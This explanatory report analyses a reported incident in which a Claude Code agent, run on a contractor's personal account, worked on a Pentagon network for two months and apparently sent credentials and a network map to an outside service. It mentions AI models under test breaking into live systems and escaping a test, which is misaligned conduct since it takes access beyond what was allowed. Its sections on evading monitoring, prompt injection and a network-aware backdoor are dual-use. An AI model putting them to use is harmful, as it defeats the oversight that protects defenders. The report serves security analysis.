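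The doubling comes from comparing two sets of commits, not from an experiment, so it doesn't prove that the assistants caused the extra leaks. People who use assistants may be less experienced, or may build more projects that need keys to outside services. Some commits made with Claude may also be counted in the wrong group, since users can remove the line that credits it. Still, the result is what one would expect if agents often write a key into a file to get a program working and their users don't check the file closely before saving it. The Pentagon agent reportedly saved code to a restricted system rather than a public one, but a key in a file there could still be sent with the file in a later request, as Dana's was.

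### Which route fits the Pentagon case

The reported facts best fit a request to an outside tool. 凤凰网 reports that the transfer happened while the agent was connecting to external tools. Antipov calls the recipient a "service" as well as a site, and a source quoted in Bot Mutiny mentions "third-party software". These descriptions suggest a tool the agent was using more than a page it happened to visit.

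The same source said that an outsider might be able to log in "if" the third-party software was compromised. A source trying to convey how serious the matter was would probably not have put it so conditionally if they had known of planted instructions. Prompt injection remains possible, because the flaw reportedly allowed it and the source may not have seen the technical evidence. But the accounts describe injection only as something the flaw could permit. An accidental leak, or a disclosure that the employee had set up without thinking it through, explains the same facts without an attacker.

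Investigators with the right records could probably settle the question.

| Record | Ordinary traffic only | Request to an outside tool | Prompt injection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code's saved transcript | The secrets appear in the conversation, with no request to the website | A request to the website contains the secrets and follows from the user's task | Text addressed to an AI model appears first, and the request that follows has little to do with the task |
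| Network log | Connections to Anthropic | Connections to the website as well | Connections to the website, and perhaps to an address that the task did not need |
| The website's own records | Nothing | A request under the employee's account or key | Possibly the planted text, or a sign that somebody collected the data |

The transcript is the most useful of these because it preserves the order of events, but it may also be the hardest to recover. Anthropic says that Claude Code keeps transcripts on the user's computer for 30 days by default, and the Pentagon agent reportedly ran for two months. Unless the employee had changed the setting or somebody had made copies, the transcripts from the first weeks could have been deleted by the time anyone found the agent.

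Anthropic might hold another copy. It says it logs the details of each connector request and response. It would normally have deleted a personal account's sessions after 30 days if the training setting was off, but could have kept them for up to five years if it was on. The sessions kept that long would have been de-identified, which might make one employee's hard to pick out. If Anthropic's automated systems had flagged a session for breaking the usage policy, it could have kept that session for up to two years. Under the July policy, Anthropic can give data to the government in response to an enforceable request, so the Pentagon would not have had to depend on the employee's computer.

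If a companion tool had copied the credentials by itself, as in the Codex case, the transcript might show nothing unusual, and investigators would need the network log to notice the extra connection. That log can show when the computer contacted the website and roughly how much data it sent. But unless the network decrypts its users' traffic, the log can't show whether the agent was following the employee's instructions or a stranger's.

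## How an agent could run for two months unnoticed

WIRED reported that the agent ran for two months before somebody identified it. The agent would have exchanged traffic with Anthropic's servers throughout that time. The explanation for why nobody stopped it sooner depends partly on what "unnoticed" means.

An agent is undetected for as long as nobody responsible for protecting the system has recognised it as something that should not be there. By this definition, a log entry that no one reads is not a detection. Neither is a colleague at the next desk who knows about the agent and assumes it is allowed. An agent could stay undetected in three ways:

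- No system recorded what it did, perhaps because it ran on a computer without monitoring software.
- Systems recorded what it did, but nothing flagged the records as suspicious.
- A system raised an alert, but nobody acted on it, because analysts never opened it or closed it as harmless.

If an analyst understood the alert and left the agent running anyway, the defenders had detected the agent and failed to respond.

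Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), an annual study by Google's incident-response company, describes attackers who stayed for an average of 393 days after planting a hidden program called BRICKSTORM on network equipment that cannot run the usual monitoring software. Many organisations delete logs after 90 days, so investigators often could not find out how the attackers had got in.

Anthropic has recorded break-ins by its own models without flagging them, and the evidence was in its files for up to three months before anyone looked for it. On 30 July 2026 the company disclosed that Claude models under test had broken into the live systems of three organisations. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that were affected, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The security company Sophos notes that the earliest break-in dated from April and that Anthropic found the activity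 by reading its own transcripts.

Security teams ignore alerts often enough that Mandiant advises them to treat routine malware warnings as urgent. Criminals who first break into a network now often pass their access to a more dangerous group. The median time before this handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, so a team that leaves minor alerts until last will usually respond too late.

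The public accounts don't indicate which of the three applied to the Pentagon agent. The sources complained that Accenture staff did not at first treat the matter as urgent. This could mean that somebody set aside an early alert, but it seems more likely to mean that staff reacted slowly after the discovery. The difference would also affect when the time limit for reporting the incident began.

### What each defence could have caught

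Claude Code encrypts its traffic, so an ordinary network log would show where each connection went, often including the website's name, but not the data it carried.

An organisation can read the contents if it inspects outgoing traffic at a gateway:

1. A program on the user's computer asks to connect to a website.
2. The gateway answers in the website's place, using a certificate that the organisation has set its computers to trust.
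3. The program encrypts its data for the gateway, which decrypts and checks it.
4. The gateway opens its own encrypted connection to the real website and passes the data on.

A gateway like this could have read the passwords in the agent's request, but it might still have let them through, because developers' programs routinely send keys and logins with their requests. Organisations also often exempt some sites from decryption, for privacy or because certain programs reject the substitute certificate. No one has publicly reported whether the agent's traffic passed through such a gateway.

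Data-loss filters search outgoing data for patterns, such as a "CUI" marking or a cloud key in a known format. They work only where the data is readable, either on the user's computer before encryption or at the gateway after decryption. Even then, they can miss an ordinary password, which has no fixed format, or a network map written as server settings, which looks much like any other code.

A list of allowed destinations would probably have been the most effective defence, because the gateway refuses to connect to any address not on the list and does not have to recognise a threat. If the reports are right, the agent reached both Anthropic and the third-party website, so either no strict list covered its route or both addresses were on the list. An organisation might approve Anthropic's address for an official account without realising that personal accounts could use it too. NIST's warning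 would not have blocked the website automatically, because NIST catalogues flawed software, not addresses.

Encryption doesn't prevent monitoring on the user's own device. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records program launches, file access and network connections, so it could have recorded Claude Code starting under the employee's account, opening a file of credentials and contacting Anthropic. But EDR mostly looks for malware and known attack techniques, and an administrator's computer routinely runs commands and opens key files.

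Mandiant suggests giving staff a set of approved tools, so that anything else stands out, and learning how AI tools normally behave, so that unusual activity is easier to spot. In one case it investigated, malware called QUIETVAULT used an AI tool already on the victim's computer to search for login tokens. A list of approved tools would have made Claude Code easy to spot by name, but without one, a popular programming tool would not have stood out much on a developer's computer.

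Unusual-behaviour alerts compare an account's activity with its own past or with that of similar users. If Dana Reyes, the invented administrator, has never worked at night, Dana's account starting a server at three in the morning should raise an alert. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) lists other signs worth flagging, including bulk requests to a service's programming interface and suspicious use of the tokens that connect one online service to another.

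An agent using a valid login (here, a borrowed one) could produce all of these signs, but so could a harmless script. Administrators work odd hours during upgrades and automate repetitive jobs. If an agent starts slowly, or is already running when the alert system learns what is normal, the system treats its pace as normal. Mandiant found that some attackers stay hidden for more than a year by using legitimate credentials and built-in tools, which make their activity look like routine administration.

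Code review is the only one of these defences that examines the agent's work instead of its traffic. A reviewer might notice that one developer is suddenly producing far more code, or that a file contains a password, but would not see what the agent had sent to a website. According to 凤凰网, Jake Williams, the former National Security Agency hacker, told WIRED that the government's automated code tests look for vulnerabilities but may not recognise a deliberate backdoor. The tests can also miss logic errors introduced during code generation. AI writes code much faster than people do, which puts more pressure on reviewers, and a reviewer with twice as much code to approve will probably read each change less carefully.

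### Who was supposed to be watching

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs the Pentagon's shared networks, including NIPRNet, and the Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command directs their defence. Army Lieutenant General Paul Stanton leads both, according to *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization* (Harper, 2026).

Below that level, the department usually monitors its network and gateways, the office that owns a system checks that system's logs, and a contractor monitors its own computers and staff. A contract can change this, for example by paying the contractor to run and monitor a government system. Nobody has published the contract in this case, so outsiders can't tell how the duties were divided.

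Who could have detected the agent depends on whose computer Claude Code was on. If it was a government computer, the department's own device monitoring and gateways had the best chance of catching it. If it was an Accenture laptop with a remote connection to the system, Accenture's software, rather than the department's, would have recorded the program starting. The traffic to Anthropic could then have left through Accenture's internet connection or the employee's home broadband, and the department would have had only records of activity by a valid account. The accounts say that the agent "ran on" the Pentagon's network, which suggests a government computer, but a reporter could reasonably use that phrase for either arrangement.

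### Zero trust and the new identity system

Older network security has strict checks at the perimeter and much looser ones inside. Zero trust drops the assumption that anything inside is safe. The US Government Accountability Office's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026) defines it as a set of principles for verifying everything that tries to access an organisation's systems. In practice, this means checking the user, device and circumstances of each request, and dividing the network into small segments so that one login gives access to only a few.

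The Pentagon's deadline for reaching its "target level" of zero trust is 30 September 2027, the end of fiscal year 2027. Stanton warned at a conference on 20 November 2026 that the technology is hard to operate. Harper quotes him as saying that handing a complex zero-trust system to a military command without training its staff and expecting it to work "is a dream". Stanton also said that the department needs to standardise its networks before it can safely automate their defence, because an automatic change to one setting could cause serious problems elsewhere.

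One of the main pieces of the shift to zero-trust security is still missing: a new identity, credential and access management system, which tracks who each user is, how they prove it and what they may use. Mitchell (2026) reports in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* that on 6 November DISA began looking for a company to build a prototype covering both NIPRNet and the secret network SIPRNet. Companies had until 30 November to submit proposals. DISA is supposed to have a department-wide system working by September 2027, less than 11 months after the search began.

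DISA acknowledged that the current system keeps identities in a fragmented set of directories, that the add-on for working across military services suffers from "severe latency", and that some workflows fail to keep roles properly separate. The fault most relevant to a coding agent is that the older authorisation methods can't respond to changes in a user's attributes as they happen. A system that could do this might accept Dana's login from a work laptop at noon but require the smart card again at three in the morning.

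That would have made the Accenture employee's reported shortcut harder, but would not necessarily have exposed the agent. DISA says the identity system shows the department "who is on the network at any given time", but an agent using a borrowed login would have appeared as the employee. DISA has not published its detailed requirements, so it is unclear whether it has asked for separate identities for agents.

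Stanton has said that the Pentagon needs no separate defences against commercial AI models that go rogue. He was responding to an incident in which OpenAI's models reportedly broke out of an internal test and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He told Harper that the defences against an AI system gaining access are the same whether or not anyone intended the attack. That seems right for an AI system trying to get in from outside, but an agent that an authorised user has logged in is already past many of those defences.

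Reaching the target level won't complete the work either. *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) reports that experts regard zero trust as a moving target, not an end state. Civilian agencies are struggling even to plan for it. GAO found that, as of August 2026, only five of 22 had fully addressed federal guidance in their zero-trust plans.

### How two months compares

Security companies call the time between a break-in and its detection "dwell time". Mandiant's figures come from the targeted attacks it investigated in 2025. The split between internal and outside discovery comes from the news site Help Net Security's reading of Mandiant's report, as quoted by the security blog ZeroHunt.

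| Type of case | Time undetected |
| --- | --- |
| Found by the organisation itself | About 9 days |
| All intrusions | 14 days (median) |
| Reported by an outsider | 25 days (median) |
| The Pentagon agent, as reported | About 60 days |
| Espionage | 122 days (median) |
| North Korean IT workers | 122 days (median) |
| BRICKSTORM | 393 days (average) |

Two months is roughly four times the overall median time that intruders go undetected, but only half the median for espionage. Which figure is the better comparison depends on how closely the agent resembled an intruder, and it differed from one in several ways.

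Breaking into a network often leaves evidence. Attackers exploited a software flaw in 32% of Mandiant's cases and tricked somebody over the phone in 11%. The agent reportedly used a login that the employee had given it, so there was no break-in to detect. Some intrusions are also discovered because the attackers tell the victim, usually to demand money, which a coding agent would have no reason to do. This happened in 14% of Mandiant's cases and helps lower the median time to detection.

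The agent should have been easier to find in other ways. Skilled intruders delete logs and disguise their programs, but nobody has reported that the agent or the employee tried to hide anything. Mandiant's figures also leave out intrusions that were never found, so true dwell times are probably longer.

The North Korean IT workers are the closest match. They get hired for remote jobs under false identities and then use the access that any employee in the job would have. Two months is fairly quick compared with how long they go undetected. But they work hard to deceive their employers, while the Accenture employee had a real job and a legitimate reason to be on the system. The comparison mainly shows that someone with valid access can go undetected for a long time. It doesn't show how quickly a trusted person's unapproved tool should be found on a well-run network, and Mandiant publishes no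 figure for that.

### Whether the Pentagon's monitoring failed

Many readers will have taken the two months as proof that the Pentagon was not watching its own network properly. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The agent operated on a network that the Pentagon defends for about two months.
2. During that time, it left traces in places that the Pentagon monitors.
3. Competent monitoring would have recognised those traces sooner.
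4. The Pentagon's defenders did not recognise them sooner.

If all four are true, the monitoring failed. But the evidence for them is uneven.

The two-month figure in the first premise comes only from unnamed sources. If the agent ran for only two weeks, the delay before detection would be close to Mandiant's median, and the argument would be much weaker.

The second premise depends on whose computer the agent used and how its traffic was routed, neither of which is public. The agent seems very likely to have left some traces, because it reportedly saved code into the system under the employee's account. But those traces might have looked entirely normal, so the third premise is also open to dispute. It's more convincing for an unapproved connection to an AI company than for a few extra commits.

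The fourth premise has the least support. Bot Mutiny does not say who identified the agent, how, or which logs they used. The Pentagon's defenders may have found it themselves after two months, which would be slow but would still count as detection. Accenture may have found it first, and the Pentagon might have missed it altogether. Or an early alert may have gone to an Accenture employee who ignored it, which would make the failure largely the contractor's.

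A separate breach has made the argument sound more plausible. Staff found hackers in Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform, during an upgrade, according to ThreatRoundup's *Air Force’s Cloud One Breached, Joining a Week of Federal Hacks* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report of 27 November. Finding them during an upgrade suggests that no alert had caught them first. But nobody has published when they got in, so they may have been there for months or for a day. They also reportedly exploited a software flaw, while the Accenture employee already had a valid login.

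A narrower criticism depends only on a personal Claude Code account having connected through the Pentagon's NIPRNet, which is one of the better-supported parts of WIRED's story. If it did, the controls on outgoing connections let a government system exchange data with an outside AI company, with no government contract covering the exchange. That would be a failure of prevention even if someone had noticed within the hour.

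## Whether the leak threatened national security

One of WIRED's unnamed sources said the leak was "100 percent a national security threat and could cause irreparable harm," in a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes at length. Just before that, the source said that if hackers had compromised the third-party software, somebody might have "the ability to log into a secure environment without anyone knowing".

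Cyberpresso quotes the "100 percent" phrase without the condition, and TechRadar put the phrase in a headline. The source's wording is also ambiguous, because "it" could mean the possible intruder or the whole affair. If "it" means the intruder, the source claimed only that a compromise of the outside software would be dangerous. If "it" means the whole affair, the source thought the exposure was a threat whether or not anyone had exploited it. That view is also reasonable, because an exposure creates a risk before anyone exploits it.

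### Threat, breach and damage

A threat is harm that could happen, a breach is an outsider gaining access, and damage is harm that somebody has suffered. News reports often blur these terms. Constantin, for example, calls the whole incident a "breach", although nobody has reported an outsider getting into the system.

| | What would show it | What the accounts report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | Working credentials within reach of someone who might misuse them | An apparent transfer of credentials to a risky website |
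| Breach | Logins from unfamiliar places, or new accounts that nobody on the team created | Nothing |
| Damage | Stolen documents, sabotaged systems or an operation that failed because of the leak | Nothing |

The evidence therefore supports, at most, the claim that the leak threatened national security, and only if the transfer happened. A threat can still be serious. The US government decides what to keep secret by estimating future harm. *Classified National Security Information* (Obama, 2009), the executive order behind the Pentagon's classification rules, allows officials to classify information if its disclosure "reasonably could be expected" to harm national defence or foreign relations.

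"100 percent" expresses how sure the source was that the situation was dangerous, not the odds that anyone would get hurt. The same source said the United States was in a conflict with Iran, which made it the worst time to be careless. A hostile state has more reason to look for a way in during a conflict, so the timing makes misuse of a leaked login more likely, but it doesn't affect whether any working login was exposed.

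### The claim, step by step

For the leak to give an outsider a dangerous way in, four things have to be true:

1. Working credentials and a network map left the Pentagon's network.
2. An outsider could obtain them from the website.
3. The credentials would open the system from outside.
4. What lies behind the login is sensitive, or leads to something that is.

Doubts about the steps add up. If each of the four steps had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 41% (0.8⁴). The 80% is only an illustration, and nobody has the information to estimate the real chances. But a 41% chance that a stranger could log in as an administrator would alarm any security team, so the source could be right about the threat even if it is far from certain that all four steps are true.

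WIRED reported only that the credentials and the map both appear to have left the network. A session token might have expired soon afterwards. The reported "passwords" would probably have worked for longer, though it is unclear from the reports what they gave access to.

The map would help someone who already had a login, though it would not let anyone in by itself. Matt Triner, the IT consultant who spoke to WIRED, said it could "help an attacker understand where the crown jewels are". Without a map, an intruder has to probe the network to see what is there, which can set off alarms. A map also stays useful longer than a password, which an administrator can change in a minute. Rearranging a network takes months, so the map may still be mostly right a year later.

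It is less clear how an outsider could get the data from the website, because WIRED's source did not know whether the service had kept it. A later hacker would have found little if the service had discarded the request immediately after processing it. If it saved requests in a log, as many services do to diagnose faults, copies could remain in the log and its backups long after the agent had stopped. The service's staff might also be able to read those copies without hacking anything, which the source's condition does not cover.

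The prompt injection flaw that NIST had reportedly flagged would be dangerous only while the agent was connected to the site, so it doesn't show whether the leak threatened national security. To read data the site had stored earlier, an attacker might need a different flaw or a break-in at the company that runs the site.

### Whether the login would work for a stranger

Several ordinary defences could have stopped an outsider who stole an exact copy of the credentials, and the accounts do not rule out any of them.

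| Defence | How it could stop an outsider | What the reports suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expiry | The credential stops working before anyone finds it | Two months of use suggest a long-lasting credential, or an employee who kept renewing a short one |
| Second factor | A password fails without a smart card or code | The agent reportedly got past the normal login controls, perhaps because the employee had already satisfied them |
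| Limits on location or device | The system refuses logins from unfamiliar networks or computers | Nothing, and the agent may have been on an approved computer |
| New passwords | The old ones stop working | The vulnerability was reportedly "patched", which may or may not have included new passwords |

The agent's success is weak evidence that a stranger would have succeeded. Suppose the cloud service used by Dana Reyes, the invented administrator, accepts access keys only from the employer's network. Dana's agent can use the key from the work computer, but a thief abroad who tries a copy gets an error message.

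On the other hand, the source seems to have believed that a stranger could get in, since the remark about somebody logging in unnoticed makes little sense otherwise. The source may have known which defences the system had. The reported task also involved starting cloud servers, which people often manage through websites they can reach from anywhere. These are reasons to take the possibility seriously, but nobody with access to the system has publicly described its login rules.

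If the reported fix included new passwords and keys, an outsider could have used the old ones only between the transfer and the fix. That period could have lasted from a few hours to two months, depending on when the agent sent the data.

Changing passwords would not necessarily remove an intruder who had already logged in. An intruder with administrative access can often create another account or a second key, which keeps working after the employee's password changes. Defenders would also have to check every account and key created since the transfer and distinguish the intruder's additions from the agent's, even though both would appear under the employee's name.

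### What lies behind the login

The system reportedly contains controlled unclassified information (CUI) and serves several intelligence agencies. A source told WIRED that the incident "puts all the data that's in there at risk", but this may overstate what the credentials gave access to. The employee was working in a coding environment, and permission to manage its servers doesn't always include permission to read every document on the wider system.

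The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the handling of classified information and CUI, wrote in June that the government must consider both as having national security implications (ISOO, 2026). In a September notice on CUI, it cited increasingly sophisticated cyber threats and foreign intelligence collection as reasons for consistent protection (ISOO, 2026). But CUI also includes tax and personal records, so a system can hold a lot of it without holding much that a foreign military would want.

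Leaked credentials can also give access to more sensitive files than the ones leaked with them. The Hacker News reported on an earlier case in which Chris Vickery of the security company UpGuard found 60,000 documents from a US military project on an unsecured Amazon storage server. None of the files was top secret, but some contained credentials for code repositories that could hold classified files. That exposure was the clearer threat because anyone could have downloaded the documents, while in the Pentagon case an outsider would first have had to get the credentials from the website.

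### How unclassified facts can add up to a secret

Jake Williams, the former National Security Agency hacker, gave WIRED two reasons to worry about an unclassified system. One is aggregation. According to 凤凰网, Williams explained that items of controlled unclassified information (CUI) may together form something that ought to be classified, such as the location of hazardous materials combined with the weak points of the buildings that store them.

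In a hypothetical example, a shipping record lists 40 drums of a toxic chemical in Building 12 of a military depot. A maintenance request lists five buildings, including Building 12, whose door alarms will not work until June. A thief would need both documents to know which of the five buildings is worth entering and how long its door alarm will be out.

Obama's order has a rule for such cases, known as classification by compilation. Officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that passes two tests:

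- The individual items do not already reveal it.
- It meets the ordinary standards for classification.

The link between the drums and the broken alarm passes the first test, because it appears in neither document. To pass the second, the information must belong to one of the order's categories, which include weaknesses of installations that matter to national security, and an authorised official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause. The link would probably qualify if the drums held nerve agent, but probably not if they held cleaning fluid. Under the order, officials must not classify information if they have significant doubt about the need to do so.

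The Pentagon applies the rule narrowly. DoD's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), the department's manual for officials who classify information, instructs them to avoid classifying data just because a lot of it is in one place, unless they can explain the damage. A large amount of CUI therefore does not by itself make a system secret. A compilation qualifies when "the whole is greater than the sum of the parts". Officials must also record these decisions in a written guide so that other staff know which combinations to protect.

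The compilation rule lets officials protect a combination of records while leaving the ordinary paperwork unclassified, but it has critics. A document in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argues that if a collection reveals a secret, officials should have classified some or all of the individual items. In the depot example, that could mean classifying the maintenance request. But an electrician without a security clearance may need to read it, and most of the buildings on the list may contain nothing dangerous. FAS's background chapter *Classification of Compilations of Information* notes that classification has unavoidable costs, so officials should reserve it for information that needs protection.

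The rule is well established. FAS quotes the same wording from the executive order that preceded Obama's and reports that the Navy told its classifiers to pay more attention to compilations.

Aggregation makes a centralised system more attractive to spies, because it may bring together documents that would otherwise sit in different agencies. It also makes the harm from an intrusion harder to judge, because investigators have to work out what the opened files reveal together, as well as check the marking on each one.

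But Williams described what an intruder could learn from the stored documents, and no account reports that anyone read them or that the agent sent them to the website. The map is the closest thing to a compilation among the data that reportedly left. A diagram of how hundreds of servers connect could show an attacker which ones to target, even if a list of one server's settings reveals little. No account mentions an official decision on whether the map was sensitive enough to classify.

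### From test code to the classified networks

Williams's other worry was that malicious code could travel to places an outside hacker can't reach. The people who use SIPRNet and JWICS, the air-gapped secret and top-secret networks, still need software. Cyberpresso reports that teams often test tools and code on NIPRNet before moving them to the classified networks. Procedures vary, but a typical transfer works roughly like this:

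1. Developers write and test a program on the unclassified network, where they can easily download the components they need.
2. Automated scanners and human reviewers check the code.
3. Somebody approves a finished version for transfer.
4. Staff carry it across on a disc or drive, or send it through a device that lets approved files pass in one direction.
5. Administrators on the classified network install it.

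The air gap blocks live connections, but the program crosses it with official approval. If an outsider had used the leaked credentials to change the code during the first step, the Pentagon's own staff could have moved the change onto the classified network. Williams said such code could behave normally on NIPRNet and then "do something malicious and undisclosed in a SIPR network".

A program can behave differently on a secret network by checking where it is running. For example, an intruder could add a few lines to a tool that sorts maintenance records. Those lines would check the network's name and give a hidden account access to the records only if the tool was on the secret network. During testing on NIPRNet the name would never match, so the tool would pass every test.

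The automated scanners that Williams warned about may not catch the addition either. They examine code without running it, mainly looking for patterns that resemble known mistakes, such as passing a stranger's input straight to a database. A deliberate backdoor (a hidden way in) may contain no such mistake. Programs normally read network names and grant access to accounts, and the scanner can't detect that nobody approved this account.

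A human reviewer has a better chance of catching the hidden lines, because a person can ask why a tool for sorting records needs to know which network it is on. Testers could also run the program in a copy of the classified environment, where those lines would take effect. Neither method is certain to work. If the agent was already saving a lot of code under the employee's name, a few more changes from an intruder using the same login might not have stood out.

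An air gap would also limit what the backdoor could do. Malicious code on SIPRNet could delete or alter records, or give an insider access to them, but sending them to a hacker abroad would be much harder without an internet connection. Sabotage is therefore a more direct danger from the backdoor than theft, unless the attacker has an insider.

Compromising the secret network with a leaked password would take more steps than compromising the coding environment. An outsider would need to get in, change code that was due to move to the secret network, and get the change past review. The extra steps make this less likely, though it would do more harm. Williams called it "100 percent possible", which doesn't indicate how likely it is. Nobody has reported that it happened, and 凤凰网 says that WIRED's article does not confirm any such case.

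A backdoor would not require a leaked password. If planted text could make the agent hand over credentials, it might also make the agent write harmful code, and the agent could have introduced an ordinary programming error without any attacker. Changing the passwords would fix neither problem. Someone would have to review the code the agent saved over the two months and check whether any of it had already moved to SIPRNet or JWICS. None of the accounts mentions such a review.

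## Which AI tools a Pentagon contractor may use

According to Bot Mutiny, WIRED noted in its October article that the Defense Department currently bars its staff from using Claude. Whether Claude was banned is only part of whether its use was authorised, because an AI tool on a government system needs permission in four respects, each from somebody entitled to give it.

| Question | Who would normally decide | The use that WIRED reported |
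| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the product allowed? | The department, through security approvals and buying rules | Disputed, and partly dependent on the dates |
| Is the account allowed? | The employer or agency that holds the contract | A personal account, with no reported approval |
| May the data go there? | The office responsible for the information | Probably not |
| May the agent act on the system? | The office that runs the system | No reported approval |

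Suppose Dana Reyes, the invented administrator, has an approved coding agent from work with a monthly spending limit. Dana reaches the limit and switches to a personal subscription to the same agent. The product is still approved, but nobody has approved the account, the data now goes to a service with no government contract, and the system's owners never agreed to let this agent use Dana's login. Even the employer's version might be allowed to suggest code but not to start servers.

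The product's name can also mislead, because it may cover several services. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the federal government, authorised Claude in June 2025 for work at Impact Levels 4 and 5. The Pentagon uses these levels for cloud services that handle CUI, the kind of information this system reportedly held. The department had also been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025.

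An ordinary subscription gives access to the commercial models, which can behave differently. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Approval for CUI applies to a particular cloud service that assessors have examined, not to everything sold under the same name. An Accenture employee who had heard that Claude was approved for CUI might have mistakenly assumed that a personal subscription was also allowed.

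### The instruction on AI-written software

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) contains the Pentagon's most direct rules on coding with AI. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed the instruction on 31 August 2026, and it took effect on 8 September. It encourages teams to use AI, subject to several conditions.

The strictest condition bars developers from entering non-public information into an AI service unless the service runs on the department's own systems and is approved for the department's personnel. Non-public information includes code, configuration scripts, infrastructure definitions, schematics and documentation. Claude Code on a personal account would not meet the first requirement, because the model runs on outside servers. The rule would cover the agent's ordinary traffic to Anthropic as well as anything it sent to the third-party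 website. The network map would probably count as a schematic or an infrastructure definition.

For the department's proprietary software, an approved service must also come with a contractual guarantee that nobody will share government data and prompts or use them to train outside models. Designated officials must be able to audit and monitor its use. A personal account provides neither the guarantee nor the oversight. Even if the employee had switched training off, they could have switched it back on, and Anthropic would have had no agreement with the government. The instruction also requires the department's organisations to follow guidance against unapproved click-through agreements, the kind people usually accept when they sign up for a personal subscription.

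The instruction also treats AI-generated code as "unverified input", which must go through the same or similar review and testing as code a person wrote. A human must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. If Dana's agent changed the colour of a button, the ordinary checks might be enough, but a change to the rules on who can log in would need a person's approval.

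Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. In the Accenture case, the agent reportedly saved its code under the employee's name, so investigators could have used such a record to find the code that needed checking.

Developers and their teams "remain fully accountable" for the security, functionality and integrity of code that AI writes or modifies, so an employee could not excuse a backdoor by saying that Claude wrote it. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, read this requirement as suggesting that personnel could be held responsible if something goes wrong.

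The instruction's section on AI covers data and code but has no specific rule on letting an agent use someone's login or start servers. The answer to the fourth question therefore depends mostly on each system's own access rules, which nobody has published in this case.

It is also unclear how directly the instruction binds a contractor. It applies to the department's own organisations, such as the military services and defence agencies, but it also covers software that others develop for the department. It would normally affect a company like Accenture through the company's contract and the rules of the systems its staff use. The instruction also does not change the Director of National Intelligence's authority over protecting intelligence agencies' systems. Several of those agencies reportedly use the system, so a second set of rules may have applied.

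The instruction probably came too late to govern the decision to connect the agent. It took effect on 8 September, only 51 days before WIRED's article on 29 October, and the agent reportedly ran for two months. Unless "two months" was rounded up, the employee connected the agent before the instruction took effect. Accenture says an investigation had already taken place when WIRED asked about the matter, so the employee probably connected it even earlier.

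### The rules before September

The need for approval predates the instruction, which cites two older policies on how a service gets approved. DoDI 8500.01 is the department's general cybersecurity policy from 2014, and DoDI 8582.01 is a 2019 policy on protecting the department's unclassified, non-public information on outside systems. Claude's June 2025 authorisation for Impact Levels 4 and 5 also suggests that approval was already required, since it would have been unnecessary if staff could send CUI to any cloud service.

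So the answer to the data question was probably no throughout 2026, at least for CUI. It's less clear whether an earlier rule covered AI coding tools as explicitly as the September instruction did, or what Accenture's contract added.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's 9 January memorandum on AI covered the terms on which the department buys AI, requiring contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use". This gave the department more freedom with the products it bought, but it did not allow employees to bring their own. The requirement also set up a conflict between the department and Anthropic.

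### How Anthropic became a supply-chain risk

The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk as a result of a failed negotiation. In autumn 2025 the department was discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and wanted the right to use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

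On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to concede. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any commercial business with the company, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an account from a law firm that advises federal contractors.

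The formal designations, dated 3 March, relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 is meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by adversaries. Section 4713 of Title 41 covers federal purchasing more broadly. Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation in a federal court in California and the Section 4713 designation in the appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit). In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) noted that it did not receive a determination dated 3 March until 19 March.

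The two designations then had quite different histories.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 March | The Pentagon makes both designations | In force | In force |
| 26 March | The California court blocks the first, from 2 April | Suspended | In force |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit refuses to pause the second | Suspended | In force |
| 27 August | The California court strikes down the first | Struck down | In force |
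| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the second | Struck down | Upheld |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case | Struck down | In force |

In the August ruling, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair process. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. Lin also wrote that it was undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor access to Claude once the model was running in a national security system.

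Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported the opposite result in Washington a month later. The judges split two to one. Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes.

Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, asked the D.C. Circuit in October to reconsider its ruling. They argued that the ruling governs the whole country because Congress gave that court exclusive authority over such designations (Vincent, 2026). The Section 4713 designation was still in force when they filed their brief and would have stayed in force into December unless the court or the Pentagon lifted it.

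### Whether the designation covered the agent

Le Recul's *Un agent Claude Code a tourné deux mois* (2026), a French account of the case, states that the Pentagon had already banned the tool from its contracts. But it also lists the start and end dates of the agent's run as unknown, so it could not have established that the ban came first.

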